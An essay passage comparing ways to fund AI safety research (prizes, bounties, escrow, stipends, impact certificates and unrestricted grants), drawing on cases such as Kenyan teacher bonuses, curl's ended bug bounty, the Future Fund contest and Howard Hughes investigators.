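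Most creators care about accuracy to some extent, and for them paying less per view may work better than an audit. Suppose a creator would give up $30 to spend an hour checking her facts, and that hour would otherwise earn her 10,000 views. At $5 per 1,000 views, checking costs her $50, so she skips it. At $2, it costs her $20, so she does it. The funder could pay $2 per 1,000 views plus a $1,400 stipend, for a total of $2,000 for 300,000 views and accurate videos.

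### Kenyan teachers and scientific authors

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) reports a trial of performance pay. A Dutch charity randomly chose 50 of 100 struggling Kenyan primary schools and, for two years, offered their teachers prizes based on the whole school's results in district exams. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary, and about half the schools won one.

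To prevent gaming, the charity counted only pupils who had enrolled before the programme started, so that schools couldn't gain by recruiting better ones. It also gave very low marks to pupils who missed the exam, so that teachers would have no reason to push weak pupils out.

In the second year, the programme schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula than the other schools, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. But roughly two-thirds of the gain came from persuading more enrolled pupils to sit the exam, and the dropout rate didn't change. The penalty meant to protect weak pupils had given teachers an easier way to raise the score than teaching better.

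Pupils who sat the exams linked to the prizes did somewhat better on them, but Glewwe and colleagues found no significant gain on separate exams unconnected to the prizes. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but they were still absent about a fifth of the time and set no more homework. The advantage on the prize formula disappeared in the year after the prizes stopped.

This is good evidence that people can raise a score without producing much of what the funder wanted. It is weaker evidence that bonuses displace other valuable work, since the researchers found no decline in anything they measured. Their estimates were imprecise, and the difference between the gains on the two kinds of exam could be due to chance. A similar trial in India found gains even on subjects the bonuses didn't cover, perhaps because preparing pupils for an exam sometimes helps them learn other things. Glewwe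 and colleagues suggest that a permanent programme or larger individual rewards might have worked better in Kenya.

Cash bonuses for scientific papers are closer to what a research funder might try. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) examined submissions to *Science* from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009. During that time, China, South Korea and Turkey began paying researchers for articles in leading journals. South Korea paid about $3,000, and some Chinese institutes paid half a year's salary or more. Germany and Spain tied salaries or promotion to publications, and six other countries tied universities' funding to them.

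| New reward | Change in submissions | Change in published papers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses for each paper | 46% more | No detectable change |
| Salary or promotion | 12% more | 34% more |
| University funding | 24% more | No detectable change |

Cash bonuses seem to have produced mostly rejected papers. Editors and reviewers at *Science* had to read them, although the journal hadn't offered the bonuses. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) points out that the damage spreads when authors resubmit a rejected paper to one journal after another.

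The study's evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only three countries introduced cash bonuses, and they published few papers in *Science*, so the plausible effect on their publications ranges from a fall of nearly half to a rise of three-quarters. When Franzoni and colleagues controlled for international collaboration and the nationality of the journal's editors, the gain associated with career rewards fell to 24%. They say they can't test whether the rewards caused any of these changes. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen suggested that pressure on researchers might explain both the bonuses and the weak submissions. The increase in submissions is the most reliable result, and it should worry a funder whose experts are already short of time.

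### Five kinds of harm

Gaming the criterion means meeting the terms of an offer without producing what the funder wanted. Glewwe and colleagues cite a study of school districts in Virginia that served higher-calorie lunches on the days of important tests. In AI safety, a researcher who gets paid for each model on which a deception detector works could choose to test it on the models where it is most likely to succeed. Her results could all be accurate and still give the funder a misleading picture of how well the detector works.

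People can also stop trying once they reach a target. A salesperson who meets a quarterly quota in the second month gains nothing by selling more that quarter, and one who has no hope of meeting it may give up. A bonus for Michaël Trazzi's follower target would have had the same flaw. Paying the same rate for each unit avoids this, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in earlier work that, under certain conditions, pay should rise linearly with results. But a constant rate doesn't give extra weight to an important breakthrough, as most prizes are meant to.

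Rivals for a prize also have a reason to keep secrets. A team that discovers during a contest that a popular deception detector fails on a whole class of models might not publish this until the contest ends, because its competitors could build on the result. Meanwhile, other researchers would keep using a faulty tool. The economist Julia Lane sees the same problem in academic publishing, where she thinks scientists hoard knowledge in order to publish first, according to a summary by IRIS (2016), a research institute at the University of Michigan. This is an expert's opinion, not a measured effect, and competitors sometimes cooperate. Three teams combined their efforts to win the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to improve film recommendations.

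A large prize may draw researchers away from more important questions, because prizes suit questions whose answers a judge can check, and those aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. Lane similarly argues that the focus on publications leads institutions to favour safer, incremental research. The Royal Agricultural Society's prizes don't seem to have moved inventors from one kind of machine to another, which is some reassurance. But Victorian Britain had plenty of inventors, whereas AI safety is such a small field that a few teams changing direction would leave a noticeable gap.

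Finally, entrants may write to please the judges. If a judge of an essay contest has published a theory about how AI systems become dangerous, entrants can see which conclusions are likely to do well. Even without prize money, people tell funders what they think the funders want to hear. In Kenya, 75% of the teachers interviewed about the programme claimed to have set more homework because of it, but their pupils reported no difference. Final reports on ordinary grants have the same problem, but a contest makes it worse by rewarding the most persuasive entrant.

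### Machine-written submissions

All these harms are harder to control when a computer can write a plausible entry in seconds. The clearest case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. From April 2019, the project paid people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Stenberg, reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the programme confirmed 87 flaws and paid out more than $100,000, or about $1,150 per flaw. He considered it a success, but ended it on 31 January 2026.

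The share of reports that described a real flaw fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, so the team had to read at least 20 reports to find one real flaw. Stenberg blames a surge in worthless AI-written reports and a decline in the quality of human-written ones. Reporters also exaggerated how serious their findings were and rarely offered to fix them. Shortly before he closed the programme, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*.

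Stenberg had tried milder measures. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that he added a form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting AI use. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He rejected an entry fee because collecting small sums from many countries would create more work and discourage some people with real findings.

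The bounty may not have been the only cause. HackerOne, which hosted the programme, compared curl with similar projects that also paid people to report flaws, including Ruby and Rails, and found no meaningful increase in their reports. Stenberg can't explain the difference. He also knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Models have improved since 2025, so a larger share of reports may now be useful, but even a good report takes time to confirm.

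An AI safety funder could spend more on checking submissions than on the bounty. Suppose an expert paid $100 an hour takes two hours to assess each submission for a $5,000 replication bounty. If 15% are acceptable, the funder spends about $1,300 on assessment per acceptable submission. That rises to $4,000 if 5% are acceptable and $20,000 if 1% are. Lowering the bounty might not help much, because entering takes almost no effort.

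Curl's experience also suggests that a bounty can survive if submissions are checked automatically before anyone reads them. Proposed changes to curl's code have caused much less trouble than reports of flaws, and each change must pass about 200 automatic checks before anyone reads it. A funder could require submissions to include code that reproduces the claimed result on the funder's computers. This would exclude most nonsense, though not every careless test, but it wouldn't work for essays and conceptual proposals.

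### Remedies and their weaknesses

A hidden test is the most direct protection against gaming. The separate exams in Kenya worked like one, because they revealed how narrow the gains were, and a funder could base the payment itself on such a test. But a hidden test covers only qualities somebody has worked out how to test, and it has to stay secret. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Even without a leak, entrants who can submit repeatedly and see their scores gradually learn what scores well, and the funder then has to pay for a new test.

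Expert panels can reward work that no test captures, such as a convincing argument that everyone is studying the wrong problem. They can also reject an entry that satisfies the rules but not their purpose. However, they use scarce expert time and encourage entrants to guess the judges' opinions. Hiding entrants' names reduces favouritism towards people but not towards ideas. If the panel's members disagree, entrants will find it harder to guess what will please them, but the panel may choose entries that nobody strongly dislikes.

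A funder can reduce secrecy by offering partial prizes during a contest, on condition that the winners publish their methods. This also pays people for useful work that falls short of the final goal. But the partial prize has to be worth more to a team than the lead it loses by publishing. If publishing would reduce a team's chance of winning a $1 million contest by ten percentage points, the team would lose $100,000 on average, so a partial prize of $50,000 wouldn't persuade it. Frequent small prizes could also lead teams to split one result into several. And some findings, such as a reliable way past a model's safeguards, may be too dangerous to publish.

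Delayed payment gives a funder time to see whether a result lasts. In Kenya, waiting a year would have shown that the score gains disappeared. If the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize had waited and paid only for the four tasks whose results held up on a larger model, they would have spent $20,000 instead of $55,000. But whether a result held up depended partly on what companies built next, which the entrants couldn't control. The longer a funder waits, the more the payment depends on luck, and the fewer people can afford to take part.

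Caps limit how much anyone can gain from a flawed target. If the creator in the example could earn no more than $1,000 a month, she would reach the cap after 20 hours and could spend the other 20 checking her facts without losing income. She might also stop working at that point, because a cap, like other thresholds, gives no reward for going past it. A cap also discourages creators from attempting the rare video that might reach ten million people. And it offers little protection against machine-written entries, since small payments still attract someone who can submit hundreds of entries.

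These remedies work better together. For a replication bounty, a funder could filter entries automatically, have an expert review those that pass, and hold back part of the money until another team has repeated the result. But each step adds to the cost, and a complicated offer may put off good researchers who could apply for a grant instead.

### Could automatic gates replace grant officers?

A proposal from April 2026 would avoid human judges almost entirely. According to the proposal, the expected surge in AI safety money will attract people who exaggerate the safety value of their work, and hiring more grant officers won't solve this. A third party would hold donors' money for an AI lab in escrow until the lab passed a series of automatic "gates".

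To pass, the lab would have to prove what its computers had been doing, using a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal the underlying data. Each processor would have a unique identity, and sensors would check whether its power use matched the declared work. A monitoring program running in a sealed part of a processor, where the lab couldn't tamper with it, would check for breaches of written rules, such as a model trying to copy itself. Any mismatch or breach would stop the funding within milliseconds.

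The proposal is right that funders shouldn't rely on what recipients say about their own work, as the Kenyan teachers' claims about homework show. Using power sensors also avoids one weakness of expert panels, which flattery can influence. But the gates wouldn't measure the value of the research. If the researcher with the deception detector were paid through this system, the gates could confirm that she ran the declared program on the declared processors for 200 hours. They couldn't show whether her experiment was a fair test or whether anyone needed the answer. A lab could pass every gate while producing useless research, and because its income depended on passing, it would put effort into compliance that it could have put into the research.

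The checks would also be incomplete. Sensors on registered processors can't detect whether a lab is renting unregistered ones elsewhere, and written rules cover only dangers that somebody has defined. Whoever wrote the rules would take over the judgement that grant officers now exercise. Stopping a payment within milliseconds would add little because it wouldn't stop a model, and a faulty sensor could interrupt a research group's salaries.

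The proposal says the necessary hardware is at an early stage, but attributes the delay to policy. It suggests that labs that accept the gates should get larger sums faster, and cheaper insurance. That might persuade a company with its own data centre. But most decisions by grant officers concern researchers' salaries, policy work and training programmes, where there is little computing to monitor. A gate also could not replace the conversations in which a grantmaker turned a $10,000 request into a $1 million grant.

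A narrower version could be useful. A funder that donates millions of dollars of computing power for safety research has good reason to check that the recipient isn't using it to train a commercial model. Cryptographic records of the work could allow that check without exposing the research. A person would still have to decide whether the research deserved the computing power.

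## Can people trust the promise, and what do they live on until it pays?

A funder that promises to pay for a result usually means it at the time, but its interests change once somebody delivers. Suppose it offered $100,000 for a convincing test of the deception detector, and a researcher has just published hers. Everyone can now read the result whether or not she gets paid, so the funder could save $100,000 by deciding that the test wasn't quite convincing. This is a commitment problem. A project grant reverses it, because the funder pays first and has to trust the recipient.

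A funder can break its word without anyone acting in bad faith. *Impact Markets*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the employee who sets the payment may get credit for keeping costs down and no blame when people ignore the funder's next offer. A foundation can also change its director or its priorities before the payment is due. Concern for its reputation will make it keep the promise only if it expects to make more promises.

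Doubt about payment discourages entrants even when the funder would have paid. In the earlier prize example, a capable team could expect $89,000 from an entry that cost $60,000. If the team thought the funder was less than 67% likely to pay, it would expect to lose money on average by entering.

### The Future Fund's AI contest

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered to pay anyone who could change its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) listed the probabilities behind the fund's grants. One was a 15% chance that, if AI able to do any human job arrived by 2070, people would lose control of it and humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential. An essay that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or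 above 75% would earn $1.5 million.

The fund would therefore judge whether its own views had changed. Beckstead and colleagues accepted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would admit a mistake. They arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, to review some of the entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay at least $200,000. The panel was a real check, but the fund could still save up to $1.3 million by refusing a prize.

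The terms also gave the fund final discretion over every award, ruled out appeals and released FTX's charity from liability for damages. The only firm promise was a minimum of six prizes, worth $195,000 in total, and larger awards could replace some of those.

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, seven weeks after the launch, as FTX collapsed. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the fund was now very unlikely to pay the prizes. One entrant had already spent a couple of weeks on research and was planning five more.

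People waiting for ordinary grants also lost money in the collapse, so it is not an argument against prizes in particular. But grantees who had received a first instalment had been paid for some work, while contest entrants had received nothing.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, ran a replacement contest that offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays on much the same questions (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It accepted work published since the day the Future Fund launched its contest. The top prize fell from $1.5 million to $50,000, but the total was slightly more than the Future Fund had guaranteed.

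### XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion

The dispute over XPRIZE Feed the Next Billion was about how the contest was judged, not whether XPRIZE could pay. XPRIZE, the foundation behind the Ansari spaceflight prize, launched the $15 million contest in December 2020 to find convincing substitutes for chicken breast and fish fillet. The three best teams would receive $7 million, $2 million and $1 million.

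Partway through the XPRIZE "Feed the Next Billion" contest, a new rule gave the main sponsor, an Abu Dhabi technology programme called ASPIRE, a 90-day right of first refusal over contestants' future investment and licensing deals. Contestants said the rule was unworkable for any company raising venture capital. AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists* reports that several well-known companies left in early 2023. Six teams reached the final in July 2024.

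In late September, XPRIZE told the six finalists that nobody had won. Four of them replied in a joint statement that the rules gave the money to the three highest scorers, provided they met every pass/fail criterion, and that the finalists had met them all. Kantha Shelke, a food scientist and one of the judges, told AgFunderNews that no team had reached the minimum scores. A contestant answered that the published guidelines contained no minimum score. XPRIZE (2024) maintained that its judges had "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare a winner.

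Outsiders can't settle this without the scores. If the contestants are right about the guidelines, the $10 million depended on a threshold they had never seen. One industry source suspected that the sponsor had found none of the products worth investing in, but admitted to speculating. The judges may also have honestly thought the food wasn't good enough, under rules that were badly written.

The contestants lost more than unpaid time. One told AgFunderNews that teams had built products to suit the contest instead of the market, matching the protein in meat even though that can spoil the taste. By contrast, people who had written essays for the Future Fund could still enter them in Open Philanthropy's contest.

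### Escrow, rules, judges and contracts

Escrow protects against a funder that runs out of money. The funder deposits the prize with a third party, which releases it when a named judge certifies the result. This would have helped the Future Fund's entrants most, although FTX's bankruptcy estate might still have pursued money that came from FTX's customers, as it did with some grants to individuals. Escrow would not have helped the XPRIZE finalists, because their judges would have certified nobody.

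The finalists needed complete rules, including any minimum score, and a ban on changing them. Under fixed rules, though, the funder may have to pay for an entry that meets the wording but misses the purpose. The Future Fund kept the right to clarify its conditions if they had "wacky unintended results", which is sensible but also lets a reluctant funder avoid paying. A funder can reassure entrants by guaranteeing the total, because if it must give the whole purse to the best entries, it saves nothing by judging harshly. Open Philanthropy did this when it committed to six prizes. The funder then risks paying for weak work, which it might accept at $225,000 but not at $10 million.

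Independent judges gain nothing personally by refusing to award a prize, but XPRIZE contestants suspected the sponsor even though the judges were nominally independent. Publishing the scores, or letting a second panel hear appeals, would have done more to reassure them. Judges who work for the funder can also be fair. Open Philanthropy used its own employees as judges and kept their names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor essays to one person's beliefs. Several winning essays argued against the worries behind its grants, including *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. But Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, conceded that another panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, so even a fair contest depends partly on luck.

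A contract lets a winner sue, which works for a vaccine company with lawyers and a ten-year supply agreement. A researcher with modest savings is less likely to take a foundation to court, and there is little to enforce if the terms give the funder full discretion. If the funder goes bankrupt, a contract only makes the winner one of its creditors. For a prize worth millions, a funder should therefore put the money in escrow to protect it from bankruptcy and fix the criteria to limit its own discretion over payment.

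### Stipends and staged payments

Even researchers who fully trust the promise need money to live on until it pays. A stipend provides that money and greatly reduces the prize needed to make the risk worthwhile. The table shows the smallest bonus that would persuade the researcher in the earlier example to try. She has $100,000 in savings and risks $60,000 on a 20% chance of success.

| Stipend | What she loses if she fails | Bonus she needs for success | Funder's average cost |
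|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $3.9 million | $773,000 |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $346,000 | $99,000 |
| $45,000 | $15,000 | $107,000 | $66,000 |
| $60,000 | Nothing | None | $60,000 |

With a $45,000 stipend, the funder pays only slightly more than for a full grant and still rewards success. The recipient still has $15,000 at stake, which gives people who expect to fail some reason not to apply. That deterrent is much weaker than in a pure prize, and it disappears for anyone who would otherwise earn less than $45,000. The funder therefore has to choose who gets stipends, which requires some of the judgement a prize was supposed to make unnecessary.

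Staged payments let the funder base that choice on work it has already seen. The six XPRIZE finalists shared $2.5 million before the final, according to Science & Enterprise, or about $417,000 each. But one contestant said every team had spent significantly more than XPRIZE provided.

Evaluating work in frequent stages takes up judges' time. Manifund tried monthly evaluations in a small fund for projects connected with Manifold, a prediction market site. Each month the judges offered to buy shares in a project at a price based on what the work was worth so far. Project leaders expected the finished work to be worth more, so nobody accepted an offer until the last round. Manifund found the judges' comments useful, but fewer judges took part each month and the final evaluation was a month late. A funder that wants staged payments to support people should pay outright for each stage instead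 of asking people to sell shares.

### Selling a share of a prize

The third way to finance the work is to sell an investor an impact certificate, which is a share of any future payment. In Manifund's example, an investor buys half of a project for $3,000. A foundation later values the whole project at $18,000 and buys the investor's half for $9,000.

Certificates are useful to a funder if investors are better than the funder at picking projects. Astral Codex Ten describes hypothetical malaria projects that cost $1 million each, of which a quarter succeed and do $5 million of good. A foundation choosing at random would spend $4 million for each success. An investor whose picks succeed half the time would spend $2 million. If the foundation buys the successful project from the investor for $3 million, both are better off by $1 million. If the investor picks no better than the foundation, there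 is no saving for them to share.

Open Philanthropy confirmed that authors who entered its AI Worldviews Contest could sell part of their future winnings. Manifund, which wasn't a partner in the contest, offered $50 for 5% of the winnings from every good-faith entry, which values an entry at $1,000. With $225,000 in prizes and 135 entries, the average entry earned $1,667, so a 5% share was worth $83 on average. A buyer of 5% of every entry's winnings would have paid $6,750 and received $11,250.

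But a buyer of one share would probably have lost everything, because only six of the 135 entries won. Nobody knew in advance how many people would enter. With more than 225 entries, the average would have been below $1,000, so even buying a share of every entry would have lost money.

The bigger danger was that authors could choose whether to sell. In Manifund's own example, an author has a 5% chance of each level of prize. Her entry is worth $5,625 on average, and Manifund recommended a price of about $5,000, so she would be foolish to sell at $1,000. An author who thinks her essay is hopeless would take the $50. The shares that are easiest to buy are therefore the ones least worth having, a problem economists call adverse selection. Few entries came through Manifund's platform, and Manifund later reported that none of the six winners did. Anyone who bought a share there presumably lost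 all the money they put in.

The amounts were also too small to support an author through a month of writing. Manifund recommended selling 10% to 20% of an essay, which at its valuation would bring in $100 to $200. That would be some compensation if the essay lost.

### What became of retroactive funding?

The best-documented trial concerned forecasting rather than alignment. In March 2023, Scott Alexander and Manifold promised to pay at least $20,000 six months later for projects that had succeeded. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Only one was profitable at the judges' first valuations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*. The organisers then raised their offers for two more and paid out about $31,000. Alexander rated the experiment four out of ten, partly because investors had put $8,000 into a project that the judges didn't especially want.

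The trial also showed how much depends on the price a founder sets. Max Morawski sold his whole project, workshops at the University of Maryland, for $300. Sixty students came instead of the ten he expected, and the judges valued the project at $7,500, all of which went to his investor. The creator of the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts like a newspaper, asked investors to value it at $20,000, but none did. He built it with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000. An ordinary grant would probably have served both founders better.

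A larger market followed in 2024, open to many subjects including AI alignment. Manifund announced that five funders, which together gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year, had agreed to consider paying for successful projects a year later. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects. All the projects on offer had already failed to get a direct grant from the same programme, so the most obviously good ones were missing. There seems to be no public account of what the five funders eventually paid.

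By then Manifund had lost some of its enthusiasm. It had struggled to attract investors and hadn't found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. The best projects in the Manifold fund had received no investment, so a simple prize would have worked just as well. It probably didn't help that, for legal reasons, investors could only donate their profits, which removes much of the appeal for anyone who wants to make money.

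FTX's collapse also removed a likely buyer. The team that ran Impact Markets, later renamed GiveWiki, spent about two years on ideas such as paying investors for each further year that humanity survived. One member recalls that after FTX collapsed, they could no longer find anyone to act as the final buyer. Some interest remained among the five funders of 2024, but they had agreed only to consider projects and had not committed a fixed sum. With so few buyers, investors have little reason to believe they will be paid.

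*What happened to impact markets*, an account by a founder of Manifund, concludes that small trials aren't worth the complication. When the founder proposed a session on the subject at a 2026 conference attended by several early supporters, nobody signed up. The founder still considers impact markets the best known way to coordinate large-scale philanthropy, but suggests that for now new groups should form ordinary companies. Small funders could then buy shares, and a large funder could pay the company a prize for good work. Investors already understand the laws involved, but many AI safety groups are nonprofits and have no shares to sell.

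### Rewards for harmful gambles

A payment for results can't fall below zero. Suppose a project costs $200,000 and is equally likely to do $1 million of good or $2 million of harm. On average it does $500,000 of harm, so a grantmaker who knew the odds would refuse it. An investor would accept, because if the funder pays the full value of a success, the investor has a 50% chance of receiving $1 million for $200,000 and owes nothing if the project does harm. In Alexander's example, a malaria treatment that might give people cancer loses more than $20 million on average, yet investors would expect to make nearly four times what they put in.

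In AI safety, a study of a model's weaknesses might help developers fix them or help criminals exploit them, and an alarming publicity campaign could win support for the cause or discredit it. Critics add that a market would attract the worst of these gambles, because the projects most in need of investors are the ones that ordinary funders have rejected.

One reply is that funders should pay no more than a project seemed to be worth before anyone knew its outcome. The Future Fund had a rule like this and refused to reward analysis that it judged harmful to publish, however persuasive. Astral Codex Ten objects that such a rule brings back the forecasting that retroactive funding was meant to avoid, although it says that spotting a possible disaster is easier than predicting success. The rule also has to bind every potential buyer, because an investor who thinks there is a 40% chance that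 some funder will ignore it would still break even on the $200,000 project.

Another option is to make investors share the losses. Payor suggests requiring insurance, backed by the insurer's own collateral, that pays out if a project proves harmful. In the example, the gamble would stay attractive unless the investor stood to lose more than $600,000 on top of the cost. Few people who need financing for a research project could find a backer willing to risk that much. Someone must also establish that harm occurred, and people still disagree about whether founding the leading AI companies was good for safety.

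Defenders also argue that ordinary investors already take such gambles, since a company's shareholders lose only what they put in. Critics answer that a harmful business can face lawsuits and lose customers, whereas publishing a dangerous idea can do immediate, lasting damage. Because of this concern, Denis, Dony and Matt, who ran Impact Markets, held no further contest that July and consulted prominent supporters of the approach.

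The objection seems strong against an open promise to reward anything that turns out well, but weak against a bounty for a replication, because a replication can't do much harm. The trials so far hardly test the objection, because they paid for things like podcasts and forecasting tools, whose worst likely outcome was that nobody used them.

### Does it pay donors to wait?

A donor whose investments grow by 20% a year needs only $402,000 today to cover a $1 million prize in five years.

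But somebody has to finance the work during those five years and will want a return too. Suppose the researcher needs $60,000 now, and an investor provides it in exchange for a payment in five years that both regard as certain. If the investor wants 20% a year, the donor must eventually pay $149,000. If the donor keeps $60,000 in shares that grow by 7% a year, they will be worth only $84,000 by then, so a grant now would be cheaper. If the shares grow by 30% a year, they will be worth $223,000, and the donor will have $74,000 left after paying the investor. Waiting saves money only if the donor's investments grow faster than the return the investor demands, and an investor who doubts the promise will demand more.

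Donors also have to consider what early money can achieve. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* calculates what the 2023 donors to Timaeus, an AI safety research group, would have gained if they had bought shares in it. Timaeus raised about $600,000 that year, and people from it later helped found Resolution, which received $160 million in 2026. If Timaeus deserves credit for a fifth of that grant, the donors' stake would have grown 53-fold. The calculation is flattering because Manifund chose a group that did well and counted money raised instead of research produced. Still, an early grant could do much worse than this and be better than keeping the money in shares.

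A donor whose wealth is mostly in AI companies might be unable to pay the prize after a crash. Putting shares in escrow wouldn't remove that risk. Using safe government bonds instead would protect the researcher, but the donor would give up the growth that made waiting attractive.

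## What is the case for funding a person with no project attached?

An unrestricted grant gives the recipient money before she starts, so she doesn't need savings, an investor or faith in the funder's later judgement, as she might with a promised payment. The funder gives up nearly all control over what she does, but supporters think this is often worthwhile. One supporter, the economist Tyler Cowen, runs Emergent Ventures, a programme of grants to individuals. He regards each grant as an investment in a person, and thinks that person will very often understand what is important better than he does.

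### Four claims about people and plans

Good research plans change, and an unrestricted grant lets a researcher switch to a better experiment without asking permission. A project grant can offer the same freedom if the funder lets grantees change their plans, so this is an argument for flexible grants of any kind, including those that start from a proposal.

Supporters also think that ability shows more clearly in someone's record than in a proposal. A proposal mostly shows how well a person describes research, and a language model can now help with that. Some believe they can tell how promising a person is in less than an hour, but need longer to assess an organisation. Critics say that a donor with a few spare hours a week can easily list reasonable organisations but will make many mistakes when choosing exceptional individuals.

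Both could be right about different donors. A donor whose friends work on unusual projects may know which friends finish what they start, and no application would reveal that. One such donor offered gifts of a few thousand dollars to friends who were doing important work and struggling for money. The donor says a strong majority of them later won grants or contracts from respected organisations. Some would presumably have succeeded without the gifts, and a donor with different friends couldn't copy the method.

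Applications also take time. If 100 people each spend two weeks applying and ten of them receive six-month grants, the applications take 200 weeks of work and the grants fund 260 weeks of research. A gift to somebody the funder already knows requires almost no application time. But a funder that advertises unrestricted grants will attract 100 applications for those too, so it is already knowing the recipient that saves time.

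The last claim is that security lets people take risks. Suppose that each year a researcher can choose a safe project with a 90% chance of a modest result, or an ambitious one with a 20% chance of a result worth ten times as much. The ambitious project is worth more than twice as much on average. But if a year without a result ends her funding, the ambitious project gives her an 80% chance of losing her job. With five years of funding, she could try five ambitious projects and have a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. This benefit comes from how long the money lasts, so a five-year project grant would provide much of it if the funder forgave early failures.

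These claims support funding a person with no project attached only if people who are good at doing research are also good at choosing what to research. Supporters expect the two abilities to go together. If they don't, an unrestricted grant may pay a very capable person to work on the wrong problem.

### The view from a recipient

In *Notes on Patronage*, Jennifer Chen (2026) describes receiving both kinds of funding. She runs meetups for people interested in rationality and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The EA Infrastructure Fund has paid for much of this work since 2023, and she sends it a report every six months. She also wants to run more experimental events whose value is harder to explain. A friend gave her $10,000 to start them, on the sole condition that she keep the friend's name private.

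Some useful spending doesn't look like a project. One woman pays extra rent for a home in Toronto where she can hold events, and has trouble finding anyone to fund a nicer one. An unrestricted grant could cover the housing without an argument over whether rent counts as charity.

Her main examples of successful patronage are two established writers. Scott Alexander has received unsolicited gifts, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped run the AI Alignment Prize, has anonymous patrons who support his writing full time. She thinks the large funders have reasonably good taste, but she doesn't trust them to choose these writers' topics better than the writers can themselves. That seems right, but both had published a great deal before anyone had reason to give them so much freedom.

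She recommends an established grantmaker for beginners, because beginners don't yet know which work matters most and reporting requirements force them to explain what they are doing and why. She also warns that personal patrons distort people's work in their own ways. She would accept such money only from people she trusts, and preferably only if she had a good alternative in case the relationship went wrong.

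In his reply to her essay, Austin Chen of Manifund said he spends a lot of time thinking about what future patrons might want to fund. Recently these have been Anthropic employees, and he finds it stressful because many are friends who are already surrounded by people seeking their money. Funding people without requiring a deliverable therefore doesn't stop them from trying to please donors, and it may leave them guessing what donors want.

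Another reader objected to her talk of "important" work, asking who decides what counts. The reader saw market prices and the recipient's opinion as possible measures. Jennifer Chen answered that markets undervalue work such as raising children, because no buyer captures enough of the benefit to pay for it properly. This is a good argument for philanthropy, but it doesn't settle whether the donor or the recipient should choose the work.

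### Howard Hughes investigators

The strongest evidence for giving researchers freedom comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appoints scientists as investigators and lets them choose what to study. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of these investigators with those of similar scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. NIH grants had short review cycles and agreed deliverables, and scientists whose projects failed struggled to renew them. Howard Hughes tolerated early failure and rewarded success over a longer period.

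Scientists were not assigned to the two systems at random, so the researchers drew their comparison group from NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's record to estimate how likely Howard Hughes would have been to appoint them, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the actual investigators (propensity-score weighting). They then compared how much each group's output changed after the date of appointment. If the Howard Hughes scientists had already been publishing two more papers a year, that gap wouldn't count as an effect of the programme.

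Azoulay and colleagues estimated that appointment as a Howard Hughes investigator raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Investigators also moved into newer lines of research and had more flops, meaning papers cited less than any of their earlier work. The flops support the idea that freedom leads scientists to take more risks. If the institute had merely picked people who were about to become stars, their worst papers should have improved along with their best.

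Selection could still explain part of the result. Howard Hughes used expert panels to choose scientists it expected to do exceptional work, and a panel may know about a promising unpublished experiment. The statistical method can't distinguish between two scientists with identical records, even if one is months from a breakthrough.

The investigators also received more money. A biologist with a bigger budget can hire more people and run more experiments, and would probably publish more under any rules. An appointment brought prestige too, which helps attract good students. The study can't separate the effects of money and prestige from those of longer support or the freedom to change direction. A funder that offered the same freedom but an ordinary salary might see a much smaller effect.

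The Howard Hughes arrangement also differs from a gift because investigators had to convince reviewers every few years that their work justified another term. The evidence therefore best supports long, flexible funding with a serious review at the end. Both groups had already distinguished themselves, so the study provides little evidence about whether to give money to a talented 22-year-old with no publications.

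### What scientists do with freedom

Fast Grants, an emergency fund for Covid-19 research that Cowen and the businessman Patrick Collison started in 2020, later surveyed its recipients about how flexible money would affect their work. Of those who responded, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. About four in five said their research would become more ambitious, and 62% said they would work outside their usual field. More than half spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications.

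The answers suggest that ordinary grants keep many scientists from the work they think is best. But people tend to describe themselves in surveys as more adventurous than they are, and the scientists didn't have to show that the new research would succeed. They had also just received unusually quick funding from the organisation surveying them. Fast Grants itself paid for proposed research on Covid-19, so it is better evidence that project grants can be quick than that funders don't need a project to fund.

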